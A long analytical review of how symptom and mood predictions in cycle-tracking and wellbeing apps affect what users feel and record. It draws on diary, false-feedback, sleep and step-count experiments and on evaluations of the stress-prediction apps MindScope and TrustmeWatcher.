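An illustration with invented numbers shows what suggestions like the one A1 accepted can do. Suppose a user has a headache on 20 of 100 days and logs all of them. The app suggests "headache" every day, and she accepts the suggestion on a quarter of the other 80 days, perhaps because she feels a little tired and the label seems close enough. This adds 20 entries:

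recorded share of days = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40.

Her record now shows headaches on 40% of days, although she still has them on only 20%. The inflated record also makes the app look more accurate than it is. If the app predicted a headache every day, it would be right 20% of the time, but it would score 40% if the company checked its predictions against her entries.

The timing of suggestions makes this worse. If the app suggests headaches only in the week before her period, she records them on 40% of days that week and 20% of days in the rest of the cycle. Her headaches then look premenstrual only because of when the app suggested them.

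The error may level off. Suppose the app instead suggests headaches on random days, as often as she recorded them in the previous round. The share of days on which she records a headache then rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and settles at 25%. If she comes to trust the app and accepts half of the false suggestions, it settles at 33%.

If she logs before seeing any suggestion, she has nothing to accept, and the record stays at 20%. Logging first removes the recording error, but not the effect of a forecast she saw that morning if it changed how she feels.

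A1's case was slightly different because she did have something to report. The suggestion changed her entry from one label to another, so the total number of symptoms is still right, but the counts for both labels are wrong. The paper describes only this substitution, so it can't show how often users accept suggestions about their own feelings.

In the closest experiment, from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked paid online workers to label the themes in 200 excerpts from other people's conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The theme "Basing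 decisions on data" was applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

GPT-4's measured accuracy rose too, from 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone to 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, because the workers who saw suggestions failed about as many comprehension checks as the others and felt more confident in their answers. Suggestions may influence experts too. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

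The effect may well be smaller in a mood tracker, because people know their own moods better than they know a stranger's opinions. But A1 was swayed when fitting something vague into a fixed list of labels, and mood tracking also requires this.

### Headaches, cramps and a good day

Three of the four researchers saw a prediction in an app and then felt what it had predicted. The fourth, A3, received no predictions. Several times, A1 saw a headache prediction and then had a headache, either straight away or later in the day. A4 saw a prediction of cramps and felt them about an hour later. One morning an app predicted that A2 would feel great and full of energy, and she did.

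They interpreted these events differently. A1 tried to separate the headaches the app might have caused from those she would have had anyway, but couldn't. She wondered whether Flo, after seven years of data on a very regular cycle, knew her body better than she did, and her trust in it grew. A4 thought the app had made her notice a sensation she would otherwise have missed. A2 was unsure whether the prediction was accurate, but felt it had given her a positive nudge.

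All three readings are plausible, but the matches could also be due to chance. If someone has headaches on a fifth of days and the app predicts one on ten days chosen at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one prediction will match a headache day and a 62% chance that at least two will. Using the journals to also count the predicted headaches that didn't happen could have helped here.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the truth lies in users' interpretations, but an app could still test whether its predictions affect users. It could make predictions as usual and hide them on randomly chosen days. If A1's headaches were just as common on days with a hidden headache prediction as on days with a visible one, Flo would simply be good at predicting them. If they were more common when she saw the prediction, it would be affecting her. This test could not distinguish headaches that the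 prediction caused from those it made her notice, since she would report both the same way. Experiments that give people false readings about themselves use a similar comparison.

At least one ordinary user has had the same suspicion. For *Flowing data*, Mohan and Jenkins (2025) interviewed 25 women aged 19 to 38 from several countries in late 2023. One had stopped tracking her symptoms because she felt that "my mood or the pain level changes according to the predictions".

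### When the period does not come

A2 began the study with a "late" period, which at one point was more than a month late. Both of her apps were in a mode for irregular cycles but still mostly labelled it late, which made her feel that her body was faulty. Stardust sometimes displayed a more neutral phrase, "This is cycle day 92", and she came to prefer that app. Once her period was more than 30 days late, Stardust stopped labelling it late. She liked the change but was confused because the app did not explain it.

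A4 had no periods at all, but Clue's perimenopause mode kept predicting that one would start soon, so she trusted its predictions less. Günther's *Introducing Clue Perimenopause*, on the company's website, presents the mode as a response to this problem. Günther writes that being told a period is "X days late" is not very helpful when the cycle is naturally changing, and promises a display that adapts. A4's experience suggests that the display can avoid that phrase and still give a useless forecast.

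These failures follow from how the forecasts work. A calendar rule always predicts another period. When none arrives, the app can call it late or move the date forward; A2 saw one of these responses and A4 the other. The more sophisticated model of Li and colleagues might do no better. Unless A2's earlier cycles had been just as long, it would probably treat 92 days without an entry as three ordinary cycles with two periods the user forgot to log. That is a sensible guess for the users aged 21 to 33 whose data the model was built on, but wrong for someone who logs carefully and isn't bleeding. A4's next period might have come within a week or never, so the app should have shown a very wide range or no forecast.

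*The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) criticises Clue for advising users to hide irregular cycles from its calculations. The advice makes sense after a single unusual event, but for someone with polycystic ovary syndrome, hiding irregular cycles removes much of the information about how uncertain the date of the next period is.

Inaccurate predictions can also make users worry about their health. Several of the women Mohan and Jenkins interviewed became anxious when a predicted period did not come, and one feared she was pregnant. Five had changed apps or gone back to a paper calendar because of poor predictions. In a survey cited by *Motivations for Use, User Experience and Quality of Reproductive Health Mobile Applications*, 73% of users said their periods came later than predicted, so apps must be telling many people with fairly ordinary cycles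 that their periods are late.

A3 had no use for period predictions because her treatment fixed the dates of her bleeding. She hoped Balance would show how her moods related to her hormones, but she found no tool for this. She received nothing based on her entries, and logging became a chore.

Other users have found Balance much more useful. Sillence, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *Menopause apps*, collected written reflections from 29 British women aged 42 to 57, of whom 22 had used Balance, and interviewed ten of them. Many said that the app's list of symptoms, which predicts nothing, had made them realise that their problems came from menopause, and some saw patterns in what they logged. A likely reason for the contrast with A3 is that these women had chosen an app because they wanted to understand their symptoms, while A3 downloaded one for a study when she felt no need to track anything.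 Hormone treatment doesn't explain the contrast, because 22 of the 29 were taking it too.

### Logging before seeing the prediction

Zhou and colleagues propose several changes to the apps but did not test any of them. The one with the most evidence is to have users log how they feel before they see a prediction. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can accept a computer's answer.

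*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the suggestion immediately chose its ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the other three designs. On those questions, they answered correctly 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the other designs and 49% for people who worked without AI.

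This supports logging first less than it appears to. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. Across all questions, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which suggests they also rejected some good advice.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied only whether people saw an AI assessment before or after making their own judgement. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. The AI assessment was wrong for the third defendant, and participants were less accurate when they saw this wrong assessment first. Order seems to influence tastes too. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries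 of product reviews had more effect on people's opinions of a product when they came before the reviews than after.

Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made people defer to the AI more.

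These failures matter less for logging than for medical decisions. A doctor who judges first and then gives in to a wrong recommendation still makes a wrong decision, but a mood tracker can save the user's entry before showing its prediction, so that day's suggestion can't affect the entry. To keep out earlier influences, the app would also have to hide its morning notifications and the countdown to the next period, which is often why people open it. Logging first also takes more effort than tapping a suggestion, and one of the women in *Flowing data* already found logging tedious during her period.

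### Labels, free text and feedback

Zhou and colleagues also want apps to tell users that suggested symptoms come from AI and may be wrong. Telling users that the suggestions come from AI probably does little. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people adopted suggestions about as readily when the screen said they came from AI as when it did not. Warning users about errors is more promising. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with about 600 participants, most of whom classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI. The warnings made participants less likely to pick up the AI's biases. But the images had right answers that participants could look for, whereas a user who wonders whether she is anxious or having obsessive thoughts has nothing to check.

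Another proposal is to drop the suggestions and show the same symptoms in the same order every day, with room for free text and for labels and icons that users create. A fixed list would have prevented A1's substitution, and A3 could have put anxiety where she thought it belonged. Clue's perimenopause mode already lets users create their own tags. The evidence that more open designs help is indirect. *Putting phenomenological theories to work* (Homewood and Vallgårda, 2020) describes a tracker that shows cycle data at home as coloured light, and reports that it led people to record more varied experiences, including positive ones. But personal labels are harder to compare between users, so an app could learn less from other people's data.

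Letting users correct predicted period dates gives an app information it lacks. Clue's *Can I manually change my predictions?* says that users can't currently change predictions themselves. They can, however, enter a cycle length by hand, which overrides the app's own calculation, according to Clue's *How can I manually edit my cycle and period lengths?*. With moods, asking for corrections could again let the forecast influence what users report. A user who sees a forecast of low mood and then answers "Was this accurate?" is judging her mood with the forecast in front of her. The app would get more useful feedback by comparing its forecast with something she had logged before seeing it.

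### Switching predictions off, or fading them

Zhou and colleagues suggest that apps tell people with irregular cycles that predictions may not work for them, and let them turn predictions off. Part of this already exists. In *New in Clue*, Friedmann announced a setting that hides predictions for users whose cycles vary too much, and Google lets people turn off the fertile window. Such a setting might have spared A2 and A4 some frustration, but only if they knew about it.

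The last proposal is an app whose predictions gradually fade out and return, so that users don't come to depend on them. Zhou and colleagues call this speculation. The proposal builds on *Removal as a Method* (Homewood, Karlsson and Vallgårda, 2020), a study in which Homewood and Karlsson stopped using Clue after three years. Both became intensely aware of their bodies and disliked the uncertainty. Karlsson went back to the app after a month. Homewood stayed away for another year and a half and gradually became comfortable without it, although she still interpreted her sensations through what Clue had taught her. When she returned, she found that her cycles had been far more irregular than she had assumed. While using the app, she had blamed her body when her period came up to a week after the predicted date.

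Participants gave up the whole app, including their records, so hiding only the predictions should be easier. But the researchers had also hoped to recruit other users, and interviewed eight, and too few were willing to stop tracking. Fading out predictions would probably have to be brief or optional, and it might not weaken beliefs that users have already absorbed. It would clearly help research, because hiding predictions in randomly chosen weeks would provide the comparison that A1 needed, as long as users kept logging.

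## Random and false readings: do people accept what a system says they feel?

A1 could not tell whether Flo had caused her headaches, made her notice them or predicted them well. The women who spoke of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" had the same problem, and they may also have remembered the days that matched the predictions and forgotten the rest. Researchers can separate these explanations if they control what people see. To do this, several teams have shown people random or false readings about themselves.

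| Explanation for a match | What happens | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | The app picks up something real about the user | People see readings unrelated to their actual state |
| Suggestion | The reading changes what the user feels or reports | People in the same state see different readings |
| Attention | The reading makes the user notice a feeling they already had | Some people get a neutral question instead of a reading |
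| Selective memory | The user recalls the matches and forgets the misses | People record every reading and feeling at the time |

Suggestion and attention are the hardest to tell apart, and merely asking about a feeling may change it. Kassam and Mendes (2013) argue that reporting an emotion may alter it, because people first have to become aware of it and assess it. To study this, they measured cardiovascular responses during a maths task meant to provoke anger or shame.

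### A meter that answered at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, tested a web page called the E-meter. They told users that an intelligent algorithm would rate how positive or negative their writing was. Users described three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge showed the supposed rating, but it moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a small bias that made it drift slowly towards positive or negative. Because the gauge did not react to short words, the algorithm seemed to be skipping uninformative ones such as "the".

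Twelve people tried the meter. Four were contacts of the researchers, and the researchers revised the page after each of those four sessions. The other eight were volunteers from a Reddit forum. The median rating was 5 on a seven-point scale ("slightly accurate"), and nearly twice as many people rated the meter accurate as inaccurate. With only 12 people, that difference could easily be due to chance. The meter also had a good chance of seeming right, because it could drift in only two directions and would match the overall tone of about half the texts.

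Users' comments on the meter are more informative than the ratings. Many users had tested it and were convinced. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times and decided that the algorithm linked family and trust with good feelings. A random meter would rise after both words about one time in four. Typing the same word five times would have been a better test, because a random meter moves in the same direction all five times only about one time in sixteen. Another user was impressed that the meter hardly reacted to a few positive words at the end of a negative text. Users could therefore take the meter as intelligent whether it moved or not.

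Users also made excuses for the meter. One said they had not given it "enough to work with". Another first called it somewhat inaccurate because one of their three events was negative, then called it "rather accurate" because the other two were positive. The user who had typed "father" and "trust" concluded that the meter was wrong, but still described how it had confirmed some of their expectations.

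Three participants seemed to believe that the algorithm could see past the text to their real feelings. One considered their writing only slightly negative, but the meter gave it the most negative rating. They explained that the week had been emotionally hard, although they had mostly written about minor problems. Springer and colleagues interpret this as a belief that the algorithm is almost omniscient. The explanation may also show how easily people can find something in their week that fits a reading. If the meter had moved the other way, the same person could perhaps have pointed to the pleasant events they had also mentioned.

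The experiment had no comparison group with a working meter, so it can't show how much less people would trust a random one. In a later study of a working version, the median rating was "accurate", only one step higher. The comparison is rough because the later study used paid online workers and a slightly different writing task.

### When users could see how the meter worked

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) trained a simple model on 6,249 diary entries from 164 users of an earlier mood app. The model gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and added up the weights of the words in a text. It explained about a quarter of the variation in people's mood ratings, and its average error was 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

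All users saw the gauge. Some also saw their words highlighted, in green if the model counted them as positive and in orange or red if negative. Since the model only added up words, the highlighting showed nearly everything the model did.

In the first of two experiments, 12 students thought aloud while they wrote. Half saw the highlighting as they typed and the others only afterwards. One student in the second group had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy, but began to make allowances for it after the highlighting showed that it had rated a sentence about a best friend's arrest as partly positive because of the words "best friend". The student quoted in the paper's title reacted in the opposite way. They had assumed that the meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words, which was close to the truth, but the highlighting, though accurate, made them doubt this assumption.

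The second experiment compared the two versions among 41 online workers. Each rated the tone of their own writing and the tone the meter had given it, and the difference between the two ratings measured the mismatch. Without highlighting, people judged the meter almost entirely by this mismatch (the correlation with perceived accuracy was −0.90). With highlighting, the correlation was only −0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. The fitted regression gives the effect of highlighting on perceived accuracy, in points on the rating scale:

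effect of highlighting = −1.41 + 1.06 × mismatch.

Highlighting lowered the meter's rating by 1.4 points when the meter agreed exactly with the user, but raised it by about 1.8 points when the meter was three points off. The estimated effect was zero at a mismatch of about 1.3 points. The estimate for large mismatches must be based on few people, since most participants found the meter accurate.

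One person could have both reactions. The paper quotes a participant as an example of both, who complained that the meter had rated "I was not thrilled" as very positive because of the word "thrilled", but also said it had done a good job on the whole.

Springer and Whittaker argue that explanations are most useful when a system does something unexpected, and can needlessly undermine confidence when it seems to be working. This is good advice for getting users to rate a system highly, but a meter that misreads "not thrilled" deserves some doubt, even from users whose own result was right. Users who lost confidence had learned something true about the meter, while those the explanation reassured gave higher ratings to a result they believed was wrong. An app that offered explanations only after a mismatch would never give one to someone like the interviewee who saw no need for them because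 her tracker seemed right so often.

The E-meter is an old system, and a current language model would have no trouble with "not thrilled", so users would see fewer obvious mistakes. However, coloured words showed nearly everything the E-meter did, and they would show much less of what a language model does. Any explanation would have to simplify, and researchers would have to test how much detail helps, as a later trial of a stress app did.

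### One signal with two labels

People may accept a reading more readily when it comes from their own body. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a study in which 64 people saw data on their skin conductance, which rises when they sweat. The researchers either left the data unlabelled or said it showed that someone was "alert and engaged" or "stressed". The labels significantly influenced which emotions people thought they were feeling. Participants described testing the system, yet they still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the sensor could detect emotions they could not observe themselves. Many of the 188 people in an accompanying survey also expected such systems to measure their emotions objectively.

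The labels did not depend on the data, so accuracy can't explain their effect. But the participants were not necessarily gullible, because skin conductance rises with excitement as well as stress, and both labels were reasonable names for arousal. The experiment is closer to A1 accepting Flo's name for a vague feeling than to someone who feels agitated believing a sensor that labels them calm, which it did not test.

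### False reports about last night's sleep

Sleep suits this kind of experiment because people can't observe their own sleep and have little to check a device's reading against. In *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, Semler and Harvey (2005) told 22 people with insomnia on three mornings that they had slept well or badly. Wrist sensors showed no difference in their actual sleep, but participants reported worse days after being told they had slept badly.

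In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), 63 people with insomnia wore a watch that showed them made-up feedback about their sleep when they got up. They rated their symptoms just before seeing the feedback and again at noon, at 3 p.m. and in the evening. By evening, people who had received bad feedback felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more tired (d = 0.55) than those who had received good feedback. The d values give the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen person from the good-feedback group would feel more alert than one from the bad-feedback group about 71% of the time.

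The feedback was false and people rated their symptoms during the day, so neither accurate prediction nor selective memory can explain the difference. The good-feedback group's mood and alertness also improved more between getting up and noon. Selective attention could still explain the difference, since people may look for signs of tiredness when told they slept badly and signs of energy when told they slept well.

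The groups did not differ significantly on a vigilance test (d = 0.12), so the feedback may have changed how people judged their state without affecting how well they functioned. But with only 63 participants, the true difference in vigilance could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, a range that includes an effect as large as the one on tiredness.

Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, did find an effect on performance. They told 50 students that a new technique could use their pulse, heart rate and brainwaves to work out how much of the night they had spent in REM sleep, a stage linked with dreaming. They also told them that people with less than 20% REM sleep tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory. The experimenter used a fake spreadsheet to give each student a REM figure of 16.2% or 28.7%. The students then heard a digit every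 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before it. Those given the lower figure got 22.1 of 50 sums right on average, compared with 34.8 for the others. How deeply the students thought they had slept did not predict their scores.

The experimenter who gave this test knew which result each student had received. When Draganich and Erdal repeated the experiment with a tester who did not know, the averages were 26.2 and 32.2, so the gap halved. In standard deviations, it fell from about 2 to 0.8. The first tester's expectations may explain part of the original gap, though effects in small experiments often shrink on repetition. In the repeat, students given the high REM figure also named more words beginning with a given letter, but the groups did not differ significantly in matching symbols to numbers or in remembering digits.

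Draganich and Erdal also argue that students were not just responding to what the experiment seemed to call for. Their evidence is that self-reported sleep was unrelated to test scores in two control groups. But nobody in those groups received a REM figure, so they had no result to match their performance to. A student who has just learned that too little REM sleep harms performance, and that theirs was too low, may become anxious or stop trying. That would be a real effect of the feedback, but different from feeling tired.

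*Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020) varied both how long people slept and how long they believed they had slept. The 16 healthy participants had eight hours in bed one night and five the next. Clocks that ran fast, slow or normally made them believe they had had either eight or five hours. This belief affected their performance. The design is better than false feedback alone because it lets researchers compare the effects of believed and actual sleep, but with 16 people the result is only exploratory.

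### An experiment that found no effect

Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022, *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*) sent 54 healthy sleepers a score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly based on a week of sleep diaries. The bad score came in red text with an unhappy face. Among the 46 people with complete data, the bad score had no significant effect on racing thoughts at bedtime, anxiety or sleep over the following week.

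The insomnia experiments measured how people felt during the day, so this result isn't a failed replication of them. Robson and colleagues suggest that one score may be too little to disturb a healthy sleeper, and that people might have believed a sensor more than a calculation from their own diary. The sample also may not have been as healthy as intended. Participants described themselves as good sleepers but averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire on which scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep. The null result is therefore weak evidence that good sleepers are unaffected by bad scores. It does suggest that a single number sent by email influences people less than a result backed by a lesson, electrodes and a spreadsheet.

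Accepting a device's reading over one's own impression can also be sensible. The British Psychological Society mentions an earlier study in which people with insomnia became less anxious about sleep when a wrist sensor showed that they had overestimated how long they took to fall asleep. The danger in the false-feedback experiments is that people defer to a reading that contains no information.

### Four weeks of false step counts

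Most of these experiments gave people one to three readings, while users of health apps see new ones every day. *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023) followed 162 adults who wore an Apple Watch for five weeks. The watch showed no step count in the first week. For the next four, it showed some people their true count, others a count 40% too low and others one 40% too high. Someone who walked 8,000 steps could therefore see 4,800 or 11,200, below or above the popular target of 10,000. Another group saw true counts and learned online about the benefits of viewing their activity more positively.

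People who saw falsely low counts thought their activity was less adequate than people who saw true counts did. They also ate less healthily, had more negative feelings and lower self-esteem, and their blood pressure and heart rate rose, but they did not walk less. These results make it harder to dismiss the findings of the shorter experiments as effects of a brief laboratory visit. They also suggest that false readings can affect more than what people say about themselves, although a poorer diet could explain some of the physical changes.

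Zahrt and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. They measured many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also recruited people with little experience of trackers, who didn't know what step count was normal for them. Someone who had worn a tracker for years would probably notice if their count suddenly fell by 40%.

Inflated counts changed almost nothing. If mood apps work the same way, a forecast of a bad day could do more harm than a forecast of a good day does good, and errors in the two directions would not cancel out. The sleep experiments don't settle whether bad news has the larger effect. The insomnia experiment with the watch gave every group feedback, so either the good news or the bad could explain the difference. In Draganich and Erdal's first experiment, the students given bad news fell far below the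 usual score on the adding test, while those given good news were close to it. But on the word-naming test in the second experiment, it was the students given good news who departed from the usual score.

### From false readings to mood forecasts

The readings in these health experiments described the past night, the day's steps or a current emotion, and none was a forecast. A forecast of low mood gives users time to dread it, as P9 did when her app showed that she was ovulating, but also time to plan an easier day. A forecast could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than a false reading about last night.

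The closest recent evidence on predictions about the future comes from choices about money. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people. In the main task, one box held $1 and a second held either $3 or nothing, and participants could take both or only the second. The experimenters said that the second box held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and was otherwise empty. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet in the first experiment, 41% of participants took only the second box, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in it. No algorithm had predicted anything, and participants did not see the supposed prediction before they chose.

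The effect also occurs with predictions attributed to human experts. In written scenarios such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had supposedly made a prediction, compared with 27% for an AI and 11% with no prediction.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw after each one what the AI had predicted. Each person got the same prediction every round, but the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came mainly from people the AI predicted would take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so taking it alone paid nothing and taking both paid $1. They may simply have learned which choice paid better. People get no such reward for fulfilling a forecast of low mood, so the experiment provides little evidence about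 whether forecasts change feelings. It does show that predictions can become more accurate without the system improving.

The comparison is also limited because experimenters invented the readings, sometimes going to great lengths to make them convincing, while a real app bases its predictions on at least some data. The less accurate an app is, the better a guide the experiments with false readings are to its effects. *Smartwatch Stress Scores Rarely Match Reality, Researchers Say* (Rehfeldt, 2025) reports on a study that found consumer watches less reliable for stress and fatigue than many users think.

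Hiding real predictions on random days involves no deception, and would have helped in the case of A1's headaches. To measure the effect of attention as well, an app could ask a neutral question such as "Any headache today?" on some of those days. Suppose that on days when the model expects a headache, users report one in the evening 20% of the time if they saw nothing, 26% if they saw the question and 32% if they saw the prediction. The question would then add six percentage points, presumably by drawing attention to headaches, and the prediction would add another six. Comparing the 20% with the rate on days when the model expected no headache would show how accurate the model is. Some of the prediction's extra six points could still come from attention, because a predicted headache probably makes people check for one more carefully than a question does.

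## Two research apps that predicted stress and mood

Other researchers built working apps that predicted stress or mood from volunteers' own data rather than invented readings, and asked the volunteers to use them for weeks. MindScope (2022) estimated students' stress from their phone data. EmotiCal (2017) forecast its users' moods and suggested activities to improve them. Today's models can analyse more data and phrase explanations more fluently. But some newer projects report only how well a model predicts, while these two also recorded what people did with the predictions.

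### How MindScope estimated stress

In *Prediction for Retrospection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested MindScope with 36 students from six Korean universities. The students used the app for 25 days, and 34 gave interviews afterwards. For the first ten days, the app made no predictions and asked the students four times a day whether their stress was low, moderately high or high. They answered 78% of the time, or about 31 times each.

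The app collected 29 features, or measurements, from each phone, covering calls, background noise, changes of location, movement such as walking and cycling, and time spent in different types of app. Some were only rough estimates. For example, the app counted the longest stretch with the screen off between 6 p.m. and 10 a.m. as sleep, so it would add an hour to the sleep of a student who put the phone away and read for an hour before bed.

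The researchers then used a method called XGBoost to train a separate model for each student. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions such as whether the student walked for more than an hour. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors, and the model adds up the results of all the trees. For the other 15 days, the app sent each student four reports a day estimating their recent stress. Students confirmed or corrected each estimate, and the app used their answers to retrain the model.

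Thirty-one answers are very few for a model with 29 features. Even if none of the features were related to a student's stress, one or two would typically show a statistically significant correlation with it by chance. The model had more data by the end, but its early explanations could easily have been based on such chance correlations.

### Turning SHAP scores into words

To explain a prediction, MindScope used SHAP, a method that gives each feature a share of the credit for a result. The shares add up to the difference between the model's average output and its output in the case at hand:

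output for this report = average output + sum of the features' SHAP scores.

An invented example with two features shows how SHAP scores are calculated. Suppose the model gives a student a 20% chance of high stress on average, but 60% today, after a short night and a long walk. With only the sleep data, the prediction would be 40%, and with only the walk data, 30%. The walk adds 10 percentage points if it is included first and 20 if it is included after the sleep, so its SHAP score is the average, 15. The short night adds 20 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so its score is 25. The two scores add up to the 40-point rise. With 29 features, the calculation works the same way but averages over far more orders.

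Kim and colleagues first tried showing the scores in radar and bar charts. These left some things unclear, such as whether a high activity score meant that someone had walked too much or should walk more, so the researchers put the scores into words instead.

MindScope showed students only the features with positive SHAP scores, which supported the prediction, and left out those that counted against it. For example, if a short night's sleep pointed to high stress and a quiet day pointed away from it, the explanation for a prediction of high stress could mention only the sleep.

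SHAP scores also describe the model, not the causes of stress. A high score for walking means that the model relied on walking data, perhaps because the student walks a lot on days full of classes. Students still used the reports to look for causes. One noticed that stress was lower on days with little walking and thought of testing this by travelling only by car. Testing the idea is better than simply believing the report, but if busy days cause both the walking and the stress, going by car won't reduce the stress.

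### What students made of the explanations

The students tried three versions of the reports, each for five days. Two versions included an explanation, which appeared after the student confirmed or corrected the predicted level. The students rated each version on seven-point scales and said in the interviews which one they preferred.

| Version | What students saw besides the predicted level | Usefulness of explanation, compared with the first version | Sufficiency of explanation, compared with the first version | Interviewees who preferred it |
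|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | – | – | About 10% |
| Categories | The kinds of data that mattered most, such as sleep or social activity | +0.75 | +0.78 | 27% |
| Details | The five most important behaviours, such as using an app more than usual | +0.97 | +1.03 | 62% |

Students rated both kinds of explanation significantly more useful and sufficient than none. A gap was expected, since the questions were about the explanation and the first version didn't have one, but it is more surprising that the gap was only about one point. Categories and details did not differ significantly, but a real difference is possible. On usefulness, details could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 points worse than categories to 0.8 points better. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

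In the interviews, however, students said that details sometimes contradicted what they remembered doing, which made the app seem less accurate. One objected to the link between sleep and stress, because people may stay up late for fun as well as for work. Others were unconvinced when the app gave the same activities as reasons for different stress levels. This was not necessarily a mistake, since a lot of walking might raise the stress estimate and very little might lower it.

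The interviews and the ratings are consistent if details convinced some students and put off others, leaving the average rating almost unchanged. Timing probably mattered too, because the complaints came mostly from students who saw the detailed version first, when the models had the least data and the app often could not generate a report. Students used each version for only five days and saw the versions in three different orders, so it is hard to tell whether the complaints were due to the detailed explanations or to the app's early problems.

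Some students preferred categories because these left them room to think. When a report mentioned "social activity", one student thought back over the social activities of the past few hours. Another valued being able to form a hypothesis and draw a conclusion independently. Kim and colleagues see this as a strength, and it may well lead to better reflection. However, MindScope measured social activity mainly through phone calls and background noise. A student who read "social activity" and remembered a tense lunch was thinking of something the app might not have detected. Some interviewees trusted categories more, but this doesn't show that the categories were more accurate, because vague explanations are harder to contradict.

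The details in the reports also helped remind students what data the app collected. The researchers had explained this at the start, but some students forgot. One thought the app collected little until the reports mentioned phone calls and movements, and was then "amazed rather than uncomfortable". Another student might have reacted less happily, but would still have learned what the app collected.

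Kim and colleagues recommend that apps begin with simple explanations and add detail as the model improves. This would avoid early disappointment, but it would also hide the model's reasoning when the model is least reliable. The experiments with the emotion meter raised the same problem, because the explanations that lowered confidence also revealed real faults. An app could instead tell users that its first predictions are rough guesses.

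### Comparing the model with a constant guess

MindScope's predictions matched the students' reports 1,177 times out of 1,842, or 63.9%. An app that always predicted low stress, without using any phone data, would have done nearly as well, because students reported low stress 61.5% of the time. Random guessing among the three stress levels would be right a third of the time.

| Result | Always answering "low" | MindScope |
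|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 1,133 | 1,177 |
| Too low | About 709 | 506 |
| Too high | 0 | 159 |
| Reports above "low" that it got right | 0 of about 709 | At most 203 of about 709 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Students reported more than low stress about 709 times, and the app's estimate was too low on 506 of those occasions, which leaves at most 203 correct. A constant guess is useless as a warning, so a model with the same overall accuracy can be more useful if it detects stress. MindScope detected some, but it underestimated stress on at least seven in ten of the occasions when students reported being stressed. It may have improved with time, as Kim and colleagues report that average performance rose from 61% to 68% during the 15 days and levelled off after about the eighth.

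A stricter test of a personal model is to compare it with guessing each person's most common answer. Suppose half the students report low stress 90% of the time, while the other half report it 33% of the time and moderately high stress 60% of the time. Always guessing "low" would be right 61.5% of the time, but guessing each student's most common answer would be right 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues don't report this comparison, and MindScope might have been less accurate than those guesses.

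*TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does report such a comparison, for a model that predicts office workers' well-being from their computer use. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 17 people rated their mood, stress, productivity and other states during work. The table shows the mean squared error and its square root, which is in points on the 0-to-6 scale.

| Method | Mean squared error on test days | Typical error (points) |
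|---|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 1.3 | 1.14 |
| Each person's own average | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Model using computer activity | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing how a person usually feels. Adding records of what the person did on the computer reduced the typical error by another 0.04 points, too little for any user to notice. Even this reduction is uncertain, because the test covered only one to three days per person.

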